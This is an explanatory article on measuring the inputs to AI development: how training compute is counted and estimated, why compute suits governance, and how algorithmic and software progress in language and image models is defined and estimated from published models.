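# Measuring algorithmic progress and training data as inputs to AI, and why compute is easier to track

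## The three inputs to AI development and how compute is counted

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes using examples. Developing them takes three technical inputs. Computing power, or compute, is the processing used to tune the network. Algorithms are the methods, including the network's design, the procedure that adjusts it and the many small choices about how to train it. Data is the text, code, images or recorded behavior that the network learns from. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls these inputs the "AI triad" and treats skilled people as a secondary input that helps produce all three.

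A system can improve because any of these inputs grows or gets better. Several usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused the improvement. People need to measure the inputs separately to explain past progress, forecast future progress, or write a rule that applies only to the largest systems. Compute has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, but no unit measures the value of methods or data. Researchers mostly measure those two by their effect on results, for example by estimating how much compute a new method saves. These estimates differ by more than tenfold, so forecasters and lawmakers have relied heavily on compute.

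### How a language model learns, and how people score it

Nearly all the measurements concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network, and a large model has many billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the main stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Post-training is the training that follows, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces the behavior that led to good scores. Inference is running the finished model for users.

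Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a random choice among four options. Two models' figures are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Zvi reports in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining alone) over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

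Users care more about whether a model can fix a bug or solve an equation than about its loss. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, measure this more directly.

A scaling law ties loss to the inputs. It is an empirical regularity: when developers train models of many sizes with the same method, the loss falls along a smooth and predictable curve as the models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2022) used a form that has become standard:

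L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the curve to a set of training runs. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten roughly halves the second term and leaves the third unchanged. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding data therefore soon gains very little.

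The constants in a scaling law hold only for one method and one kind of data. Using more compute moves a developer along the curve, whereas a better architecture or a cleaner dataset gives a different curve. Sastry and colleagues note that better architectures and training algorithms have steeper scaling laws. They also warn that a smooth fall in loss doesn't reliably predict performance on particular tasks, which can jump. Some researchers attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer to a math question. Others reply that all-or-nothing success is what matters in practice, and that there is no easy way to choose a smoother measure in advance.

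### Two ways to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The similar unit FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures a chip's speed.

For a standard language model the total follows from N and D. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by some incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Learning then requires a pass in the other direction, to work out how the loss would change if the numbers inside the network changed. That backward pass has two such calculations to do, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values that link each layer to the layer before it, so it costs about four operations per parameter. Together that makes six operations per parameter per token, and over the whole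 run

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The approximation leaves out some computation, such as the comparisons between tokens in a long passage, which grow with the passage's length. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N must be the number of active parameters. If the developer trains on the same data twice, D doubles.

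The other way to count starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for memory, other chips or repairs. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s would need about 91 days to perform the 6.3 × 10^24 operations in the example. An outsider who knew the cluster and the dates but wrongly assumed 30% would underestimate the compute by a quarter. If a developer reveals only what a run cost, analysts can divide that by the hourly price of a chip to estimate chip-hours and then calculate compute the same way, but this adds another uncertain number.

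The research organization Epoch AI applies these methods to published models. The November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is about a 10,000-fold increase over the period. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. It estimates that the largest training run Epoch AI knew of at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 80 times the compute in the worked example.

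Training compute has grown because developers use more chips at once, train for longer and have better chips. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is roughly consistent with the observed growth. Of the three sources of growth, longer training is closest to its limit. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach about nine months around 2027, and longer runs make little economic sense. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and single sites already have a lot of capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat the training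 of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, 23 times a month.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of the inputs through which to govern AI, and they rest the case on four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs conspicuous facilities. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable. And its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. They grade the other inputs on the same properties:

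| | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium |

Events since 2024 mostly support the grade they gave compute for detectability. Their example of a large installation was a cluster of 20,000 H100s drawing a little over 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds these sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, and estimates their size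 partly from building permits and company disclosures. No comparable approach can detect a training method, which may be a few lines of code, or a dataset stored on a rack of disks.

Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner could still hide a data center by putting it underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images of a known data center also don't show which model is being trained there, or whether the machines are training anything. Finding that out requires the owner's records.

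Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with finite capacity. If one developer is using it, another cannot, and its holder can always cut off access. A published method is harder to restrict because anyone can copy the paper for free. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Data falls in between, because an owner can keep a collection private but loses control of it once copies circulate. In practice, access to chips is very uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips.

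Restrictions on access to compute are also imperfect. US export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, yet China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is evidence against compute's excludability but for its detectability, because servers that cross borders appear in customs statistics and copied files do not.

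Anyone with sales data can measure the quantity of compute by counting chips and looking up their specifications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, estimates that the AI chips sold up to then matched more than 15 million H100s in computing power and would draw over 10 gigawatts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that since 2024 each quarter's sales have added about 2.5 times as much computing power as the same quarter a year earlier, down from roughly six times in 2023. Hints of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Chip counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents because a raw count misses differences in speed. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, raised its shipments by about 65% between two quarters of 2026, to around 800,000 units, but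 the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

Data deserves its "medium" rating because anyone who holds a dataset can count its tokens. But the count reflects the amount of data and little of its value, since a page of spam counts the same as a page of a textbook. The "medium" for algorithms seems too high, because methods have no unit to count. One can only measure the difference a method makes, which depends on what it is compared with.

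Compute differs most plainly from data and algorithms in how concentrated its supply is. In 2024, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data center graphics chips that year. Google's growing chip program has given Nvidia more competition in design, but it does not make manufacturing less concentrated. Training text comes from across the internet, and new algorithms can come from any laboratory or university.

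### Where the count runs into trouble

Compute is easier to measure than methods or data, but it can still be hard to estimate because both formulas need facts that leading developers now often keep private. The quality of an estimate depends on which facts are missing.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It grades its estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as "high-precision" because it is based on a parameter count and a dataset size. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main evidence is a comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI uses this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold difference. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is marked "speculative" and is based largely on the probable size of its sibling models.

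How much these errors matter depends on how the estimates are used. A threefold error in one model's estimate is small compared with the 10,000-fold rise since 2020, and the fivefold annual growth rate can stay roughly right despite many such errors, as long as they do not all drift the same way. But if a law imposes duties on any model above a stated amount of compute, a ninefold range may leave outsiders unable to tell whether a given model is covered. Epoch AI names Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with an estimated total above 10^26 FLOP, but those data exclude secret models and any announced models for which it cannot make an estimate.

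Industry totals such as chip sales are a poor substitute for figures on individual frontier training runs because, as Epoch AI notes, much of the world's AI compute sits outside the top laboratories. Estimates for single companies are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It puts Google DeepMind's use at the end of 2025 at between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

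Even with full disclosure, it would be unclear which compute to count. Training compute normally means the compute used in the final run that produced the model, which leaves out the large amount a developer uses before that. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws on press reports to conclude that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. In 2025, research and training together took about half of the company's compute. Developers use experiments to find better methods, so some of what later appears as algorithmic progress came from compute that isn't counted in any model's total.

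Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. The model first generates attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on some or all of those attempts at the usual six. These tokens aren't in the pretraining dataset, so an outsider who puts the size of that dataset into C = 6ND misses all of this work. In early 2024 the omission seemed harmless, and Sastry and colleagues wrote that such enhancement typically takes much less compute than pretraining. It has since become harder to ignore. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling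 up post-training on a smaller model. Someone tracking only pretraining would have seen the drop but missed the growth in post-training. The 6ND estimate also leaves out any compute that another model used to write the training data.

Operations also vary in precision. Chips can run faster by storing numbers in 8 bits or fewer instead of 16, at some loss of precision. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that halving the number of bits usually roughly doubles peak operations per second. C = 6ND gives the same total in either format, although the 8-bit run may need only half the chip time. The hardware formula does depend on the format, so an analyst who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit can be off by a factor of two. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues use the term "operations" instead of "floating-point operations". They add that the procedures for measuring training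 compute are not fully standardized.

The measured growth of hardware also depends on the unit. OpenAI's disclosed capacity tripled each year in electrical power, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it quadrupled each year in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The choice of unit can also change which data center ranks as the largest. New Carlisle is the largest by power, but Colossus 2, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is the largest by computing capacity. Colossus 2 uses about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, half of what the 2024 cluster of actual H100s drew per chip. Growth can also be measured in spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports nearly $10 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against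 $433 million in all of 2023.

The gap between a chip's arithmetic speed and its useful performance is widest when it runs AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent keeps a long history in memory and adds a little to it at each step, so the speed of memory and of the links between chips can matter more than arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that takes these into account. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. By this index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips equals eight of its older H200s, a far larger advantage than their arithmetic speeds suggest.

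The index rose 4.6-fold for all AI chips sold to date between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only 50% of the peak computing power. However, the index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The gap between the two growth rates may also narrow, because the next step in Nvidia's line should multiply the index per chip by about 2.2, compared with eight for the step to the GB300.

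## What algorithmic progress means as a quantity

The usual measure of a better training method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which one would have to multiply the old method's training compute to match the new method's results.

Suppose a developer reaches a certain loss with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a new architecture reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^24, a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Developers rarely use such a gain to cut spending, because a better model is worth more to them than a cheaper one. If this developer spends the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the new architecture, the model should do as well as the old architecture would have done with 18 × 10^24, provided the gain is still 3 at that scale. The run's effective compute is then 18 × 10^24 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If training compute grows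 fivefold in a year and the gain grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

Software progress is any fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and algorithmic progress is the part of that fall that comes from better methods rather than better data. Much of the literature uses "algorithmic progress" for the whole fall, so two estimates of it may not measure the same thing.

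A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain more generally as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The single number is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute, which in the example is f(6 × 10^24) = 3.

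Scaling laws show when the function is constant. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as a·C^(−p) under the old method and as b·C^(−q) under the new one. Setting the old loss at C equal to the new loss at C/f(C) gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method's loss falls more steeply, the gain grows with compute. For example, with p = 0.06 and q = 0.08, the exponent on C is 1/4, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large. The function can also be undefined, because if the old method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute will let it match a new method that reaches a lower one.

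### A first measurement: AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first simple measurement of this kind. They started from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their copy included the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark. They then took later networks, mostly from public code with the suggested settings, and calculated the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. They did this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the dataset and the number of passes.

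By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, so it was about four times as efficient overall.

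The 44-fold estimate is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62, and if its developers had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the step size shrank when training the later networks, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. The rate of progress also varied by task, and they found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years. For image classification as a whole, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later attributed about 45% of the improvement to better algorithms and about 45% to more compute.

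Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute. They imagined scaling up a 2012 method until it matched a 2018 system, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used by the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image recognition became 25 times as efficient, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their work more speculative. The estimate applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to runs that mostly trained other kinds of systems, such as game players.

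### Progress as a residual

AlexNet is small enough to retrain, but retraining a frontier language model with the methods of five years earlier would be very expensive, so analysts usually rely on published models. They estimate how much improvement the growth in compute alone should have produced and attribute the rest to software.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithmic progress to the Solow residual. Economists can measure a country's output, its workers' hours and its stock of machines and buildings, but they can't directly measure how productively it uses its labor and capital, so they infer it. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, and the growth of labor and capital, each weighted by its share of income, accounts for 2 percentage points. The remaining point is the residual, which economists read as productivity growth.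 It includes better technology, but also better management, better-educated workers (if the count of hours ignores schooling) and any error in the other figures.

If an AI model's capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, then A is capability divided by T. A therefore includes the effect of anything that raises capability without raising recorded compute, such as better data. It also includes measurement errors. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute by half, its algorithms will look twice as efficient as they are.

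The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues reject this assumption, citing Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and offer an extreme alternative in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 100, and dividing it by T gives an apparent efficiency of 10. If compute then rises to 20 and the algorithms stay the same, capability becomes 400 and the apparent efficiency becomes 20. An analyst would wrongly report that the algorithms had become twice as good.

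GPT-2 is a well-documented example of how much can end up in a residual. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project, matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a rough breakdown of the reduction: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering optimizations and 8× from better data. He did not check these guesses in detail, but if they are right, "algorithmic progress" over those seven years was 5× counting only learning algorithms, 12.5× with engineering included and 100× with data as well. Cunningham and colleagues, using GPT-2's loss instead of its test scores, estimate that the training compute needed to match it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026,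 or about 2.5-fold a year.

### What the definition leaves open

A compute-equivalent gain depends on which result the two methods have to match. A model trained on carefully chosen educational pages may answer science questions much better than one trained on pages linked from Reddit, as GPT-2 was, but predict ordinary web text no better. The gain from the educational pages would then be large if measured on a science benchmark and close to 1 if measured by loss on web text. The gain also depends on the level of performance to be matched. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho (2024) cites an analysis of image recognition in which the time for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold with the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown were reassured to find similar efficiency doubling times, 16 and 17 months, at two different levels, but two levels are a small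 sample.

The choice of reference method can determine whether any algorithmic progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger language models that all use the same method, a Transformer with a mixture of experts. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind almost all of today's language models, and a mixture of experts activates only part of the network for each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, the standard architecture before the Transformer, but stays at 2× when measured against a plain Transformer. The gain over the LSTM grows because the models keep getting bigger and the Transformer's advantage widens with compute. The constant 2× rests on an estimate that a mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August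 2026, cites later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. This would make the growth positive, but it would still come from scaling up a method that developers already had.

When the gain depends on scale, its measured size also depends on whether one scales the old method up or the new one down. Ho raises the question of which to do but doesn't settle it. In the earlier example, the gain grows as the fourth root of compute. Suppose it is 10 for an old-method run of 10^20 FLOP, so the new method can match that run with 10^19. If the new method gets 10^20 FLOP instead, the old one needs about 2.15 × 10^21 to match it, which is a gain of 21.5. Both gains are correct, even though both comparisons start from a run of the same size.

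The AlexNet figure measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities falls. This rate is needed to estimate how soon smaller developers will be able to afford today's capabilities. Predicting how fast the best models will improve requires the rate at the frontier, which is harder to observe because it depends on how well old methods would have performed with more compute than anyone used with them. Researchers can estimate this by training small models with the old method and extrapolating, but the extrapolation often covers several orders of magnitude.

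Either catch-up or frontier progress could be faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons for both possibilities. Catch-up could be faster because followers can train on an existing model's outputs and know that the goal is reachable. But if extra compute brings quickly diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods may be worth an especially large multiple of compute there, which would make frontier progress faster.

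The post estimates catch-up at between 16× and 60× a year for 2023–2025, depending on how one averages across capability levels. The rates being averaged range from about 9× to 30,000× a year, so the exact number is unreliable. One critic suspected that a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used more training compute than they needed, which made it easy for later models to match them with less. Without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the range was 16× to 44×, still well above the usual figure of about 3× a year for pretraining. Part of the difference arises because the post uses benchmark scores, which reflect gains from post-training and from tuning models to the tests.

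### Engineering that saves time instead of operations

A compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP leaves out some of the most valuable work in AI, which makes training faster and cheaper but barely changes the number of operations. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, reorganizes the comparisons between tokens so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. Quantization, the use of number formats with fewer bits, speeds up the arithmetic, and other engineering raises utilization. Gundlach and colleagues list FlashAttention among the advances their measure excludes, and Hernandez and Brown did not count lower precision or better utilization.

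Counting only operations can leave out much of the fall in training costs. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image network than AlexNet, had fallen tenfold. Over a shorter period, entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of reaching that accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Those savings came partly from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of them.

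Whether this engineering counts as compute or as algorithmic progress depends on how the analyst measures compute. If the measure is the number of operations the chips performed, it already includes the gains from higher utilization, and crediting those gains to algorithms would count them twice. If the measure is chip-hours or dollars, it doesn't include the gains, so they count as algorithmic progress. Either convention works if the analyst applies it consistently.

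These savings are also limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit. A reply to Byrnes's post lists published utilization figures for large training runs: 30% in 2019 (on a single chip), 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers spent most of their effort in those years keeping utilization steady as clusters grew.

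### Changes that add abilities

Other advances let a model do something new. Early language models could handle only short passages, but later changes let them work with whole books or code repositories. Multimodal models accept images and sound as well as text. Training on human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to adjust the model, turned text predictors into usable assistants.

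The compute saved by these changes is sometimes a meaningless quantity. A model that takes only text cannot describe a photograph however long it trains, so the compute-equivalent gain from adding image input is infinite or undefined. Hernandez and Brown faced a milder version of this problem. Scaling up an early game-playing method to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at Go, might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and nobody will run that experiment. Their measurements start when a capability first appears and leave out the progress that made it possible, so Hernandez and Brown thought 44× might greatly understate progress in image classification.

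Human-feedback training is a borderline case. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it counts as an efficiency gain, because a small model with it can match a larger one without it. That is reasonable for a benchmark that the larger model could eventually have passed, and the gain is then finite. For abilities the old method could not reach, a list of what is new is more informative than a multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues come to a similar view and recommend tracking efficiency, stability, capability and deployment cost separately.

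### Amodei's fourfold guess

These choices are behind a disagreement over a widely quoted estimate of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that developers constantly find "compute multipliers". Most are small, around 1.2×, some are around 2×, and a very few are around 10×. A 2× multiplier lets a company get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which is the same rate as Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months, and guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4× a year.

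Byrnes doubts it. At 4× a year, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000×, and even on a generous reading he thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000×. To see where such a number could come from, he sorts the advances in language models into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and well-chosen settings |
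| Longer context | Cheaper memory of earlier tokens | Important, but he has no figure |
| Optimizations for a particular setup | FlashAttention, quantization, parallel training | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written and synthetic text, distillation | Substantial, but he has no figure for training |
| Changes that efficiency describes poorly | Human feedback, long reasoning, images | Not a multiplier |

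He suspects that much of the rest is double counting. In his example, Anthropic uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, which someone inside the company could fairly call a 1.5× multiplier. If the company had doubled its chips, it would now perform twice as many operations per second as before, but an outsider who multiplied the twofold growth in compute by the 1.5× improvement would wrongly calculate threefold growth. The same applies when engineers adapt a model to a new chip's faster low-precision arithmetic, because the hardware figures already include the chip's higher peak speed.

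The argument is sound as a warning about multiplying the two numbers but weaker as a refutation of Amodei, partly because Amodei was guessing at the rate in 2025 and did not say that it had held for seven years. Byrnes accepts that distinction but would be surprised if progress had been much slower in 2020, when more easy improvements were left to find. Byrnes also has no experience of training language models, as he says himself, while Amodei has seen unpublished results. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, guessed at an even faster 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but his figure includes data and post-training, and he believes better data accounts for much of it.

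Amodei's estimate of 4× a year also includes gains from new hardware and from using hardware more efficiently, which he notes the older 1.68× figure left out. He used the 4× to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained Chinese model, was roughly where the existing trend in costs would put it. The source of a saving doesn't matter for that argument, and the estimate involves no double counting if it is read as a fall in the dollar cost of a given capability. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which would leave about 3.1× a year for methods, data and engineering together. With the 49% that Epoch AI reports for the years since 2023, the remainder is about 2.7×. A calculation of effective compute could use only that remainder, less any gain in utilization.

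## Estimates of software progress from published models

Analysts can estimate how fast software is improving without retraining any models. For each published model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and some measure of capability. They can turn these into a rate of improvement in two main ways.

The simpler way is to draw lines on a graph. The analyst picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The analyst plots the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line falls by one power of ten in a year, software progress at that level is 10× a year. Repeating this for other levels and averaging the results gives a rate of catch-up progress.

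The other way is to write a formula for how capability depends on compute, data and the date, and fit it to all the models at once. The analyst then counts any improvement associated with the date, rather than with compute or data, as software progress. This method makes better use of a small dataset because it also includes models that set no records, but if the formula is wrong, the estimated rate of software progress will be wrong too.

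Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula of this kind to over 120 image-recognition models. They were wary of measuring progress toward a single target, as Hernandez and Brown had done with AlexNet's accuracy, because the result depends on how hard the target is. New methods look unimportant if old networks could have reached the target with a little more compute, but seem to explain nearly all the progress if old networks might have needed an enormous amount. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, each of which grows with the actual amount used and over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5× improvement a year, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months (8× to 1.4× a year). They found no discernible improvement in how well newer networks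 used data.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for higher accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. The split depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose an old network scores 60%, more compute alone would raise it to 70%, a new method alone would raise it to 75%, and both together would raise it to 80%. If compute is added first, it and the method each get credit for 10 points. If the method is added first, it gets 15 points and compute gets 5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over all possible orders, giving the method 12.5 points and compute 7.5 in this example. By this rule, algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement between ResNeXt-101 and a later network, BiT-L.

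### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The 3× a year figure that most later writers quote comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered data on over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and 231 had all the information they needed. They measured capability by perplexity on three text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, because researchers had reported results on them for many years.

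They started from the standard scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and replaced the numbers of parameters N and training tokens D with effective amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y0 is a fixed reference date. The rates g_N and g_D describe how quickly better software stretches each parameter and each token. If g_D is 0.69, for example, one token does the work that two did a year earlier. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

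L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year (Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year (Y − Y0))

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. Fitting the formula gives α, β, α_year and β_year, and division then gives the two rates. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

The fitted values were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year. These make g_N about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90, which gives a halving time of just under nine months. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamplings of the data, and the median halving time was 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year. They round this to eight months, which is 2.8× a year.

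The fit can't support the conclusion that nearly all the progress came from better use of data, although the two rates imply this if taken at face value. Neither α_year nor β_year individually differs significantly from zero, and in the resampled data one tends to be high when the other is low. Their combined effect is much more stable. The formula also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so the estimate covers both.

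Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months. Versions in which the exponents change over time predicted almost as well as the preferred one, so these data can't show whether the gains depend on scale. As a separate check, they drew lines on a graph for three capability levels, which gave halving times of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level, 5.9 for GPT-2's and 6.9 for Gopher's, or rates between 1.7× and 4.1× a year.

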